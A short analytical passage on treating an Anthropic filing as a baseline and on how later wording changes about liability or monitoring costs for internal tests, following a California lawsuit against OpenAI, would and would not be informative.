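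Changes between versions of a filing are more informative than any single version. Anthropic filed this one three weeks before California sued OpenAI, so it is a useful baseline. If a later version adds a warning about liability for internal tests, or a specific cost for monitoring them, the lawsuit would be a plausible reason. The new wording would show only that Anthropic's lawyers had noticed the lawsuit. Researchers would still have to check whether the company ran its tests differently.
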